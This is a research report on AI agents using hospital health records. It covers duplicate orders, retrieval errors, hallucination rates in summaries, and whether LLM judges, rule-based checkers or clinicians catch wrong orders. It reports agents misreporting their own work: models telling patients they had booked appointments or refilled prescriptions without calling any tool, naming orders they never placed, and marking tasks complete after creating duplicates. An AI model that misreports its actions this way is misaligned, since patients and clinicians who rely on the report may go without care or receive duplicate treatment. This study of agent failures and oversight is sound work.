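Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, tested this on tasks from MedAgentBench, with a server that carried out the writes. MedToolFault is their set of deliberate faults. Besides lost replies, it includes temporary server errors, out-of-date results, and results that belong to another patient. MedGuard is a layer of ordinary software between the agent and its tools that tries to repair the damage. It handles a write in four steps:

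1. Before sending the order, it searches the record for equivalent orders and notes which ones exist.
2. If the request times out, it searches again.
3. If exactly one new equivalent order has appeared, it concludes that the server stored the order and doesn't resend it.
4. If none has appeared, it resends the order once. If the search fails or finds several new orders, it leaves the outcome as unknown.

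The clearest result comes from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, tested on 60 tasks in which the server stored the write but the reply got lost. Software that simply retried failed requests created 51 duplicates. The agent on its own created five, and with MedGuard it created none. The other eight set-ups also had no duplicates with MedGuard, although two of those had none without it because the agents rarely produced a correct order.

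Across all the faults, the nine set-ups failed between 32% and 68% of the time on tasks they could do when nothing went wrong. MedGuard raised their success rates by 14 to 47 percentage points. A run succeeded only if it gave the right answer and made the required changes and no forbidden ones.

Telling the agent to check was much less effective. In a follow-up with four models, the researchers gave agents a written checklist for verifying patients, results and writes, along with the same access to the record. These are the success rates for three of them when faults occurred:

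| Model | No help | Checklist | MedGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.8% | 51.2% | 71.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 49.0% | 59.9% | 79.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 70.0% | 69.4% | 92.2% |

The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed no clear benefit from MedGuard over the checklist. It could do few of the tasks even without faults.

For the other three, reading was as much of a problem as writing. Turning off MedGuard's checks on reads lowered their success by 7 to 16 points, compared with 5 to 7 points for its checks on writes. The drop was larger for reads partly because more of the chosen faults affected them, but the results still show that an unreliable connection is a risk for query tasks too.

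MedGuard didn't make every agent safer. The researchers counted runs that left a forbidden change in the record, such as a duplicate or an order with the wrong content. Among 202 tests per set-up that required a write, the count fell from 67 to 5 for Gemma-3-12B but rose from 125 to 174 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 22 to 71 for Phi-4-mini. This is probably because the guard helps orders get through without checking whether they are right, so an agent that writes bad orders gets more of them into the record.

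On another set of tasks, however, MedGuard reduced Qwen3.5-9B's successes from 481 to 297 out of 732, because it replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general one that didn't explain why a request had failed. The agent then kept repeating the same invalid request.

### When checking the record isn't enough

The read-back method assumes that a stored order shows up in searches immediately and that nobody else is writing the same order at the same time. Neither assumption always holds in a hospital. When Zhan and colleagues hid a stored order from the first search after the timeout, all four models they tested with MedGuard failed all 60 tasks. The guard's search found no order, so resending it appeared correct.

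An experiment outside medicine suggests that better models don't solve this either. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on office tasks such as charging customers, sending emails and opening support tickets. The six strongest, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, almost always checked before trying again. When the server had completed the request and only the reply was lost, they made duplicates in 0.5% of runs.

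But when the original request was still on its way, the agents created duplicate orders in 56% of runs. They checked for the order, found nothing, and sent it again, and then the first request arrived too. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate at 25%, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 68%.

Li proves that when the delay has no known limit, no amount of checking lets an agent both ensure that a request goes through and rule out a duplicate. If a request times out because it was lost for good, an agent that wants to finish the task must resend it at some point. The agent will also resend a request that is merely slow and arrives after that point, because everything it can see until then is the same, and this creates a duplicate.

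Waiting longer before checking helps if the delay is short and predictable. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes got 99% of runs right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour got only 84% right, and an hour would be a long wait for an urgent drug.

A search that can miss recent entries can be worse than no search. The strongest models made duplicates in about 30% of faulty runs when they could search for a write, but in only 13% when they couldn't. Without a search, they usually asked a person.

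The more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. If a second request arrives with the same label, the server doesn't carry it out. When every tool accepted these keys, agents nearly always used them, and duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key the first time or changed it when they retried.

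Smaller models may need help reusing the right key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a valid key and an extra one. Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the extra one was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Two larger models in the same family, Sol and Terra, got all 40 right under both names. Software that attaches the key automatically would avoid the problem.

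A hospital can't use either study to predict how often it would see duplicate orders, because the researchers caused the faults on purpose. The rates show what happens after a fault, and nobody has measured how often such faults occur between an agent and a working EHR. In a hospital that places thousands of orders a day, even rare faults would add up.

### What the agent reports afterwards

Duplicates are harder to deal with when the agent doesn't mention them. When agents made a duplicate in Li's tests, they reported the task as completed in 90% of runs. In 80%, they also listed no uncertain actions, although the report had a place for them. Many of these agents had no sign that anything was wrong. Some had looked for the first request, found no trace of it and sent a second one that worked. In other runs, the agent sent one request and got a normal success message, but the network had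 delivered it twice.

Some weaker agents report actions they never attempted, which may leave a patient waiting for medicine that nobody has ordered. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as healthcare assistants on the same 1,200 scenarios with simulated patients. The models had tools to book appointments, request refills and update details. Qwen3-Next-80B often told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it had not used any tool, and Qwen3-235B sometimes did the same.

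The researchers don't report how many of these false claims there were. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored the conversations using a log of every tool call, so they could compare the agent's claims with its actions. Qwen3-Next-80B passed on workflow accuracy in 58% of conversations, compared with 98% for the best models. That score also covers other mistakes, such as acting before the patient had agreed, so not all of the 42% that failed involved false claims.

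Size and cost don't fully explain the problem, since GPT-OSS-120B, another open model with fairly low scores, rarely invented actions and usually offered the patient an alternative when a tool couldn't do something. The strongest Claude and GPT models never claimed to have finished a task when they hadn't used a tool. That doesn't rule out the failure in PhysicianBench, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named orders in their notes that they hadn't placed.

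Strong models also made a smaller mistake that wouldn't show up in a log of tool calls alone. Some Claude agents booked an appointment for July 3, and the tool returned the right date, but the agents then repeatedly told the patient it was on July 2, so the patient would have turned up a day early.

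## How reliable is retrieval, and is read-only use safe?

The agents that told patients July 2 when the booking was for July 3 had made a reading error, although reading records is supposed to be safer than changing them. MedAgentBench's query tasks are only a mild test of reading, because the agent gets the codes it needs and usually has to find a single value. On a harder set of questions, the best agent of 2025 answered only half of them correctly. Hospitals already use AI tools to search and summarise charts, and evaluations of these tools keep finding errors, although most don't count omissions. Read-only use can still cause harm, but it is safer than letting an agent place orders.

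### Finding the data but missing the answer

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 2,931 questions that originally came from hospital staff. Each concerns one real patient, with identifying details removed. A patient's record averages about 9,000 resources and about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), which is too much for the models to read at once, so the agent has to choose what to fetch. Four in five questions need at most two resources. For about 24% of questions, the right answer is that the record contains no matching information.

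The researchers scored retrieval and answers separately. Recall is the share of the needed resources that the agent fetched, and precision is the share of the fetched resources that it needed. They compared five designs, all using OpenAI's o4-mini here:

| Agent design | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes one FHIR search | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| Fetches all resources of one type, once | 41% | 58% | 22% |
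| Fetches once, then analyses the data with code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Fetches as often as it likes | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Fetches as often as it likes and uses code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

The design with the highest recall gave the fewest correct answers. Letting the agent use code barely changed what it found but raised its score from 20% to 50%. Without code, the agent has to pick out the relevant entries by reading everything it fetched, which may include the patient's every lab result and vital sign. On questions about such observations, the agent without code found 61% of the resources it needed but answered only 0.7% correctly. A program that always returned "nothing found" would score about 24% overall, better than two of the five designs.

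Lee and colleagues describe several failures in detail, and in these three the agent wrongly reported that something was absent:

- **Ostomy output.** The question was how often staff had recorded the output from a patient's ostomy (a surgical opening) since a certain date. The agent searched the procedures, found no match and answered 0. The right answer was 68, because the hospital stored these entries as observations.
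- **Respiratory rate.** The agent searched with a standard international code, but the hospital used its own. The agent replied that there was no such measurement that day.
- **Famotidine.** The agent fetched the right prescriptions for this stomach drug but looked for its name in the wrong field. These prescriptions linked to a separate resource that held the name. The agent answered 0 instead of 1.

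A doctor who reads "0" can't tell whether the patient never had the drug or the agent looked in the wrong place.

The 50% isn't an error rate for hospital use. The test included questions few doctors ask, such as when a patient's respiratory rate first fell below 23 that day, and the researchers limited every model to 32,000 tokens of context, much less than current models can handle. With the best design, the four models tested were also within six points of one another. The design therefore mattered more than the choice of model, so a hospital can't judge a search tool by which model it uses.

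A small test on a real hospital database went better, at least in the first step of choosing and running searches. *EHR-MCP* (Masayoshi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) connected GPT-4.1 to the records of Keio University Hospital in Tokyo. The model consistently chose and ran the right search tools across six infection-control tasks and eight past patients. The famotidine case shows how an agent can still go wrong after running the right search.

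Accuracy can also fall when agents are given many tasks at once. In *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave agents batches of retrieval, extraction and dosing tasks. A single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% with five tasks at a time to 16.6% with 80. When a coordinator passed each task to a separate agent, accuracy fell only from 90.6% to 65.3%. A tool that works well on one chart may therefore do badly when a hospital uses it to screen many patients at once.

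### What a doctor who asks once can expect

Real questions are often vague. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2026) introduces EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark in which another model plays the user and starts with an incomplete request. The agent has to find out what the user wants, match everyday words to database entries and write a database query. For example, a user may ask about the brand name Lopressor when the database lists the drug as metoprolol tartrate.

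In 286 tasks, the user refines a question by adding conditions. In the other 80, the user changes goal depending on what the agent finds, for instance by asking about a related drug if nobody received the first one. The researchers ran each task five times. These are the results for four of the seven models, as percentages of tasks:

| Model | Refined question: average | At least once in five | All five | Changed goal: average | At least once in five | All five |
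|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 81.3 | 96.5 | 57.7 | 35.8 | 66.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.3 | 91.3 | 47.6 | 30.0 | 65.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 64.5 | 87.1 | 35.3 | 28.5 | 53.8 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.7 | 87.4 | 25.5 | 21.2 | 50.0 | 2.5 |

The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time reaches about 60 percentage points. For a doctor who asks once, the average matters most. With o4-mini, she would get a wrong answer about one time in five when she refined her question and nearly two times in three when she changed her goal. The 96.5% figure counts any correct answer in five attempts, so it would help only someone who could already recognise the right one.

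Of the 286 refined questions, o4-mini answered 165 correctly every time, 111 only sometimes and 10 never. On those 111, it was right about 61% of the time. A doctor can't tell from one answer which kind of question she has asked. Asking again helps a little, since at least one answer must be wrong if the two differ, but matching answers may both be wrong.

Some of the variation comes from the simulated user, who words requests differently each time, as real doctors do. Many of the tasks also involve counting patients across a database, which is closer to research than to bedside care, and newer models have since replaced all those tested. But users usually ask only once. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 75% of sessions with ChatEHR, Stanford's tool for questioning a patient's chart, consist of a single exchange.

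### The right code from the wrong patient

An agent can also read a value correctly without noticing that it belongs to another patient. *Clinical Agents Don't Care* (Klang et al., 2025) tested this with real emergency department records. Agents were told to copy diagnosis codes from the headers of ten visits into a patient's record, and they could enter "UNKNOWN" or abstain when unsure. In one batch, all ten visits belonged to the same patient. Three other batches each included one altered visit, which had either another patient's whole header, a medical record number with one digit changed, or a shifted age.

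Across 1.2 million tool calls, the six models usually copied the code despite the mismatch. GPT-4.1 flagged the swapped header in 17.4% of runs but never flagged the smaller changes. GPT-4.1-nano flagged 4.4% of swapped headers and fewer than 1% of the other changes. GPT-5-chat never flagged a mismatch, although it gave no response in 12.6% of cases.

In this failure, the agent misses a warning sign while reading and then writes one person's diagnosis into another person's record. A summary tool with the same weakness wouldn't change the record, but it could show the doctor another person's diagnosis. The experiment had no read-only condition, so it doesn't show how often that would happen.

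A tired person copying codes might miss a changed digit too, and an altered age could be a typing error. Ordinary software can compare two record numbers perfectly, so a hospital needn't leave this check to a model. The check matters because a misfiled result can look normal. *Large Language Models in Clinical Neurology*, a systematic review that discusses the experiment, gives the example of genetic test results assigned to the wrong family, which could mislead relatives about their own risk.

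### How a wrong answer can harm a patient

Suppose a patient's potassium was 3.2 yesterday and is 4.1 today. A doctor asks for the latest result, and the agent reports yesterday's. She applies the dosing rule correctly and orders 30 mEq of potassium for a patient who needs none. The pharmacist sees a doctor's order with a sensible dose. The agent has written nothing to the record, and the mistake looks like the doctor's unless someone compares her order with the agent's answer.

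A missed allergy can cause harm in a similar way. The official allergy list may be empty while an old note describes a severe reaction to penicillin. If the agent searches only the list, it will report no allergies, and the doctor may stop looking. The EHR's automatic allergy warning may not help, since it usually relies on the same list. The agent causes harm here only if the doctor would otherwise have found the note, which is hard to establish afterwards, so such harm is easy to undercount.

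Text from a read-only agent can also end up in the record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that staff at Duke University's hospitals also used Scout, a chart-search tool, to draft notes. If a clinician signs a draft that contains a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the chart, and the next search may retrieve it as evidence.

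### Error rates in live hospital use

Several hospitals have checked what their tools produce, but each counted something different:

| Tool | Evaluators checked | Result | Counts omissions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, Stanford | 719 summaries | 2.33 unsupported claims per summary | No |
| IP Insights, seven-hospital system | 671 summaries | 11.79% of facts flagged | No |
| MedAgentBrief, Stanford | 100 summaries | Omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20%, hallucinations in 2% | Yes |
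| Scout, Duke | 187 claims from a trial | None fabricated | Not in this check |

Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 clinicians in September 2025. Shah and colleagues broke its summaries into single claims and compared each with the record. The average summary had 0.73 hallucinations (claims with no support in the record) and 1.60 inaccuracies (claims that contradict it). Typical errors during the pilot included mixed-up numbers, events in the wrong order and actions credited to the wrong person.

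Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7. The sample covered a tenth of the conversations over about twelve weeks, so ChatEHR probably produced more than 16,000 unsupported claims in that time. The figures don't show how many of them mattered, because they don't distinguish a misdated clinic visit from a wrong drug dose. Users' ratings can't show this either, because only about 5% of users give any.

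The highest count comes from IP Insights, a summary tool made by Epic, a major EHR supplier. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an evaluation of the tool by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues. An automated detector flagged 11.79% of facts as hallucinated, or about seven of the roughly 60 facts in each summary. The detector agreed with physicians on about 97% of 295 facts, though these came from only five summaries. If every disagreement was a false alarm, the true rate would be closer to 9%.

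The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. Hospital notes repeat each other a great deal, so a good summary might need few of them, and Yesil Science's description of this as cherry-picking may be unfair. The tool's inconsistency is more worrying. When it generated a summary again, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time, so two doctors who open the same chart may read different accounts of the patient.

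MedAgentBrief, which drafts accounts of a patient's hospital stay, is the one tool in the table whose evaluators counted omissions. Eleven Stanford physicians received drafts for their own patients, so they were well placed to notice what was missing. They reported that more summaries had omissions than had inaccuracies or hallucinations, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. Some omissions are unavoidable, because a draft written overnight can't include what happens the next morning. The physicians judged most unedited drafts harmless and reported no severe harm.

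Users thought the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but epocrates reports that the median time fell by at most 2.9 minutes for five of the seven physicians measured, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Users may still have found the work less tiring.

### What a reader can and can't check

The best evidence for read-only use comes from Scout, which links every claim to its source. In a randomized trial across seven specialties, clinicians with Scout finished their tasks 37.6% faster. Their work was more complete and, within a margin set in advance, no less accurate. People also miss things in long charts, so going without such a tool has risks too. One pilot user of ChatEHR at Stanford reported that almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to identify a patient's tumour. ChatEHR then found a diagnosis from another hospital, which led the pathologists to the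 answer.

The absence of fabricated claims in the Scout trial is encouraging, but with none in 187, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.6%. Yeh and colleagues didn't measure accuracy again after the wider launch, which brought the total to 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users.

A reader can use the links to check what an answer says, but has to search the chart again to find anything it left out, which is the work the tool was meant to save. At Duke, the tool's settings can also cause omissions. Between May and July 2026, the hospital phased out the option to search a patient's whole history in favor of a two-year window, which would miss a severe drug reaction described only in an older note. Full-history searches had cost a median of $1.51, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window.

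Checking even the visible claims can use up the time a summary saves. At ten seconds per fact, checking a 60-fact summary takes ten minutes, which is all the time Shah and colleagues assume a ChatEHR query saves. Users therefore have good reason to check only the claims that look odd, and fewer claims look odd in well-written text.

A pilot at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, suggests that fluent AI writing can make clinicians check less carefully. Across 100 admissions, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The residents may have made fewer edits partly because the prose needed less work, so the pilot doesn't prove that fluency made them careless. Not all clinicians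 trust these tools, either. In the IP Insights survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

Even accurate retrieval can expose private information to the wrong person. Duke's security testers tried to make Scout reveal data from other patients' records and failed. But they found that an early standalone version relied on the EHR to control who could see which patient's records instead of checking permissions itself. The developers fixed this and other problems before the wider launch.

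Read-only uses carry very different risks. If a doctor asks for the note that mentions a previous stroke, she can open it and see within seconds whether the agent was right. If she asks whether the patient has ever had a stroke and the agent answers no, she can't check that by opening a single note. She needs to know which parts of the record the agent searched and how far back it went, and even then she is relying on it to have recognised any evidence of a stroke in what it read.

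## Can people or software catch a wrong order before it takes effect?

A hospital can let an agent draft orders and have a clinician sign them, so a mistake takes effect only if the clinician misses it. Software catches most errors that are visible in the order itself, such as an impossible dose, but fewer of those that can be found only by checking the order against the patient's record. Clinicians miss many errors of both kinds. If the agent omits an order, there is no draft to reject. Software can help clinicians a great deal, but when it fails, those who rely on it miss more errors than they would have without it.

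### What the reviewer has to look at

Take the potassium order again, where the right dose is 30 mEq for a level of 3.2, with a repeat test the next morning. Here are three ways to get it wrong:

| Mistake | What the reviewer sees | What would reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The dose is 300 mEq | An order with an absurd dose | The order itself |
| The patient's latest level is 4.1 | An ordinary order for 30 mEq | The lab result |
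| The agent forgets the morning test | A correct drug order | The original instruction |

The signing screen can make a mistake easier or harder to see. If it shows the latest potassium level next to the dose, a reviewer can spot an unnecessary potassium order for a patient with a normal level almost as easily as a 300 mEq dose. An order for the wrong patient can look correct unless the reviewer remembers which patient the instruction was about.

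### The alerts that hospitals already have

EHRs already warn clinicians about some unsafe orders. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, analysed a test in which hospitals enter unsafe orders for made-up patients and record which ones trigger a warning. In 2018, hospitals that used a drug database called Medi-Span caught, on average:

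- 97% of drugs the patient was allergic to
- 81% of excessive single doses
- 36% of drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis
- 22% of drugs that were unsafe at the patient's age

An excessive dose often shows in the order, while allergies, diagnoses and ages are in the record. Hospitals still caught nearly all the allergies, so errors of this kind aren't always hard for software. It needs the relevant fact in a field it can read, and the hospital has to switch the rule on. With every alert switched on, Medi-Span itself caught all the unsafe orders in seven of the eight categories. (Two of the researchers work for its supplier.)

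Hospitals have a reason to leave some alerts off. Clinicians override more than 90% of drug interaction warnings, according to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review. Hospitals' scores on the test have since risen to about 75% overall, but they are still lower for orders that must be checked against more of the record, such as a dose that is too high for a patient with poor kidney function.

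### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read the instruction, the order and the lab results together, so it might catch errors that nobody has written a rule for. Ghafouri tested this in November 2026 by making 416 faulty copies of 193 correct MedAgentBench runs, each copy with a single error. Because so few of the original tasks call for a drug, Ghafouri added 15 tasks for patients who needed potassium or magnesium. Even so, a script rather than an agent produced 32 of the 34 correct runs with a drug order.

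Six open models then judged every run, correct or faulty, separately. A rule-based checker, which is ordinary software with access to the record, checked the same runs. These are the shares of planted errors that each caught:

| Planted error | Cases | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
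| Wrong code for the drug, test or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Order placed without the required lab check | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Decision contradicts the lab result | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Order reported as done but never sent | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Agent misreports a value | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |
| All errors | 416 | 84% | 87% | 71% |

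The row about contradicted lab results includes potassium ordered for a patient with a normal level and drugs withheld from patients who needed them. The average judge missed 22% of these errors, even though it was given the lab result. A checker with a fixed rule caught them all, because ordinary software can easily compare a number with a threshold. That checker missed every wrong code, which nearly all the judges caught.

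Together, the checker and a majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. The rate would probably be lower in a hospital, because Ghafouri designed both the errors and the checker, and several of the checker's rules match a planted error almost exactly. Mistakes that nobody anticipated would be harder to catch.

The judges had the most trouble catching misreported values. Voting made the result worse, as it tends to when the typical judge is more likely to miss an error than to catch it. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that the value contradicted the record. These judges may have thought that a wrong number in the answer didn't matter if the order was right, but a doctor might act on that number later.

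Medical training didn't make a model a better judge. MedGemma, Google's medical version of its Gemma 3 model, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges caught all nine.

### False alarms

A judge that flags everything will catch every error, so Ghafouri also measured discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct counterparts that it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The judges saw different amounts of information:

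| What the judge saw | Correct runs flagged | Discrimination, error leaves the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changes the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | 54% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Also the agent's requests | 39% | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Also the server's replies | 7% | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 6% | 0.81 | 0.59 |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged over half of the correct runs and couldn't tell them from faulty ones. Seeing the order helped, but false alarms fell to 7% only when the judges also saw the data from the record. Seeing the agent's reasoning didn't help overall and made the judges worse at spotting misreported values, perhaps because a confident explanation made the wrong number look right.

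Some results are worse than the low average suggests. Judges flagged 95% of the orders placed without a required lab check, but their discrimination for this error was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct versions. In the correct versions, the agent had looked up a result and placed an order because of it, which is the kind of order a hospital would most want reviewed.

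When errors are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can make most warnings false. If 1% of 10,000 orders were faulty, the best judge would catch about 85 of the 100 faulty orders and raise roughly 250 false alarms, so only 25% of its warnings would be correct. If 5% were faulty, 63% would be correct. Clinicians who already override most drug-interaction alerts may not read these warnings any more carefully.

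The instruction given to a reviewing model can matter as much as the model itself. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes drafted by three AI scribes, tools that write up a visit for a clinician to sign. Changing only the reviewing model's instruction moved the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The instruction made little difference in Ghafouri's study, where it changed discrimination by at most 0.10, but the errors in that study were clear-cut. A hospital can therefore learn little from a supplier's detection rate unless it knows what the supplier told the reviewing model to look for.

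Doctors don't always agree on what counts as an error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluated a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during real visits. Physicians who rated the same visits agreed only modestly on whether there was an error (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The tool reduced treatment errors by 12.7% according to the physicians' ratings and by 21.5% according to GPT-4.1's. Both results suggest that a model can help as a second reader in ordinary care, but the estimated benefit depends on the rater.

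### Clinicians who check a machine's draft

The most direct test of whether people catch AI errors used patient messages rather than orders. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained an inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to correct each error adequately. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

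These messages were simulated, and doctors may be more careful with patients they know. In real use, clinicians seem to avoid some of the bad drafts. An automated check in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found 0.69 errors per draft overall, but 0.27 per draft in those that clinicians used.

Clinicians are less selective about advice on treatment. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a 2026 study of primary care in Africa, found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the model's responses (7.8%). Clinicians appeared to follow 67 of these (58%), 25 fully and 42 partly. They were treating real patients and could have ignored the model.

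Human checking can work much better than this. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI note-taking, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. However, a misheard word often makes nonsense of a sentence, while a fluent draft can read well even when it is wrong.

Pharmacists are usually the next people to see a drug order, and they miss errors too. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) had two junior pharmacists in Shanghai review 213 real prescriptions, 62 of them inappropriate. Without help, the pharmacists missed 28 of the 62 (45%), including six of the 11 with a wrong dose. With warnings from Qwen3-14B, a small open model, they missed one and took half as long.

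That is a striking improvement, but Qwen had flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, so the pharmacists never had to find an error it had missed. Qwen also flagged 15 appropriate prescriptions, and the pharmacists wrongly accepted five of those warnings. Most of the prescribing errors were drugs that didn't match the diagnosis on the prescription. Neither the model's input nor the study's data included lab results, so an order for potassium could have passed even if the patient's level was normal.

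The results were less clear in harder cases. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, planted 91 drug problems in 40 complex hospital cases. Pharmacists found 46% of the problems on their own and 61% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy on dosing problems fell from 52% to 43% with the model's help. The sample is small, but a wrong dose suggestion may be worse than no suggestion.

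### When the software is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured it in 120 medical students who prescribed for made-up patients. Every case contained one serious prescribing error. The students missed:

- 49% of the errors when they had no alerts
- 8% when an alert correctly identified the error
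- 78% when the software failed to flag the error and flagged a safe drug instead

The researchers warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and gave them a drug reference to check. The students still left out the safe drug in 64% of the cases with a false alert.

These figures give a rough idea of how good an alert system has to be. If it flags a share s of the errors, students miss 8% of those and 78% of the rest:

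share missed = 0.08s + 0.78(1 − s)

This equals the 49% they missed without alerts when s is about 0.41. If software caught 81% of errors, as the hospitals' alerts did for excessive single doses, the students would miss 21%. If it caught 36%, the rate for drugs that a diagnosis makes unsafe, they would miss 53%, slightly more than with no alerts. However, the false alert in each bad case may have distracted them, and experienced doctors who ignore most alerts would be helped less and harmed less by them.

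*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomized trial, found that wrong advice from a language model also harms doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six made-up cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Doctors given correct recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 28 points.

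Experienced clinicians are better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they are still often misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. Lower trust isn't reliable protection either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a small study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them.

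None of these experiments had clinicians sign orders drafted by an agent. A draft order may cause more automation bias than an alert, because the clinician only has to sign it, whereas an alert interrupts her and requires a decision. But she may also read an order more carefully than a message, since her name goes on it.

### Orders that never reach the reviewer

An agent may report an order it never placed, as PhysicianBench's agents often did in their notes. A clinician reviewing a queue of drafts won't see anything wrong, because the order isn't there. Ghafouri's judges caught 80% of such cases on average, and the rule-based checker caught them all by comparing what the agent reported with what it had sent.

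If the agent neither places the order nor mentions it, there is no report to compare. MedGuard can check whether an order the agent sent has arrived, but not whether the agent should have sent one. To catch the omission, a person or program has to determine independently that the order was due. For potassium, a program could list every patient with a low result and no replacement order. But it would need a separate rule for each kind of omission, and nobody can write a rule for every referral a good doctor would think of.

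LLM judges may not fill that gap. Ghafouri cites work by Fox and colleagues in which such judges detected added or altered content in AI-written notes but did little better than chance on omissions. People also struggle to spot omissions because they have to think of what should be there. A clinician who gave the instruction herself has a better chance of noticing that the morning test is missing than one who signs drafts for a colleague's patients.

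### How often clinicians enter the wrong order themselves

People also make mistakes when they enter orders, and hospitals can count some of them automatically. The "retract-and-reorder" measure counts orders that a clinician cancels within ten minutes and then places for a different patient within the next ten. The clinician most likely had the wrong patient's chart open. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) reports 11,537 wrong-patient events among 21.4 million orders in one large health system in 2018, or about 54 per 100,000.

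Some of these events aren't real errors. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* estimates that at least 76% are real, which would leave about 41 per 100,000. A similar search for drug orders that clinicians quickly cancelled and re-entered with a new dose found 20,153 among 5.5 million, or about 370 per 100,000. In interviews soon after wrong-patient orders, 81% of the errors were attributed to interruptions.

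Benchmark failure rates and the hospital rate of 54 per 100,000 orders measure different things, so an agent that fails 6% of benchmark tasks, or 6,000 per 100,000, is not necessarily more than a hundred times worse. A benchmark failure can be any mistake, including a correct number in the wrong format, while the hospital measure counts one kind of mistake among all orders, most of them routine. The hospital measure also includes only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected within minutes, so it leaves out the ones they never noticed, including those that harmed someone.

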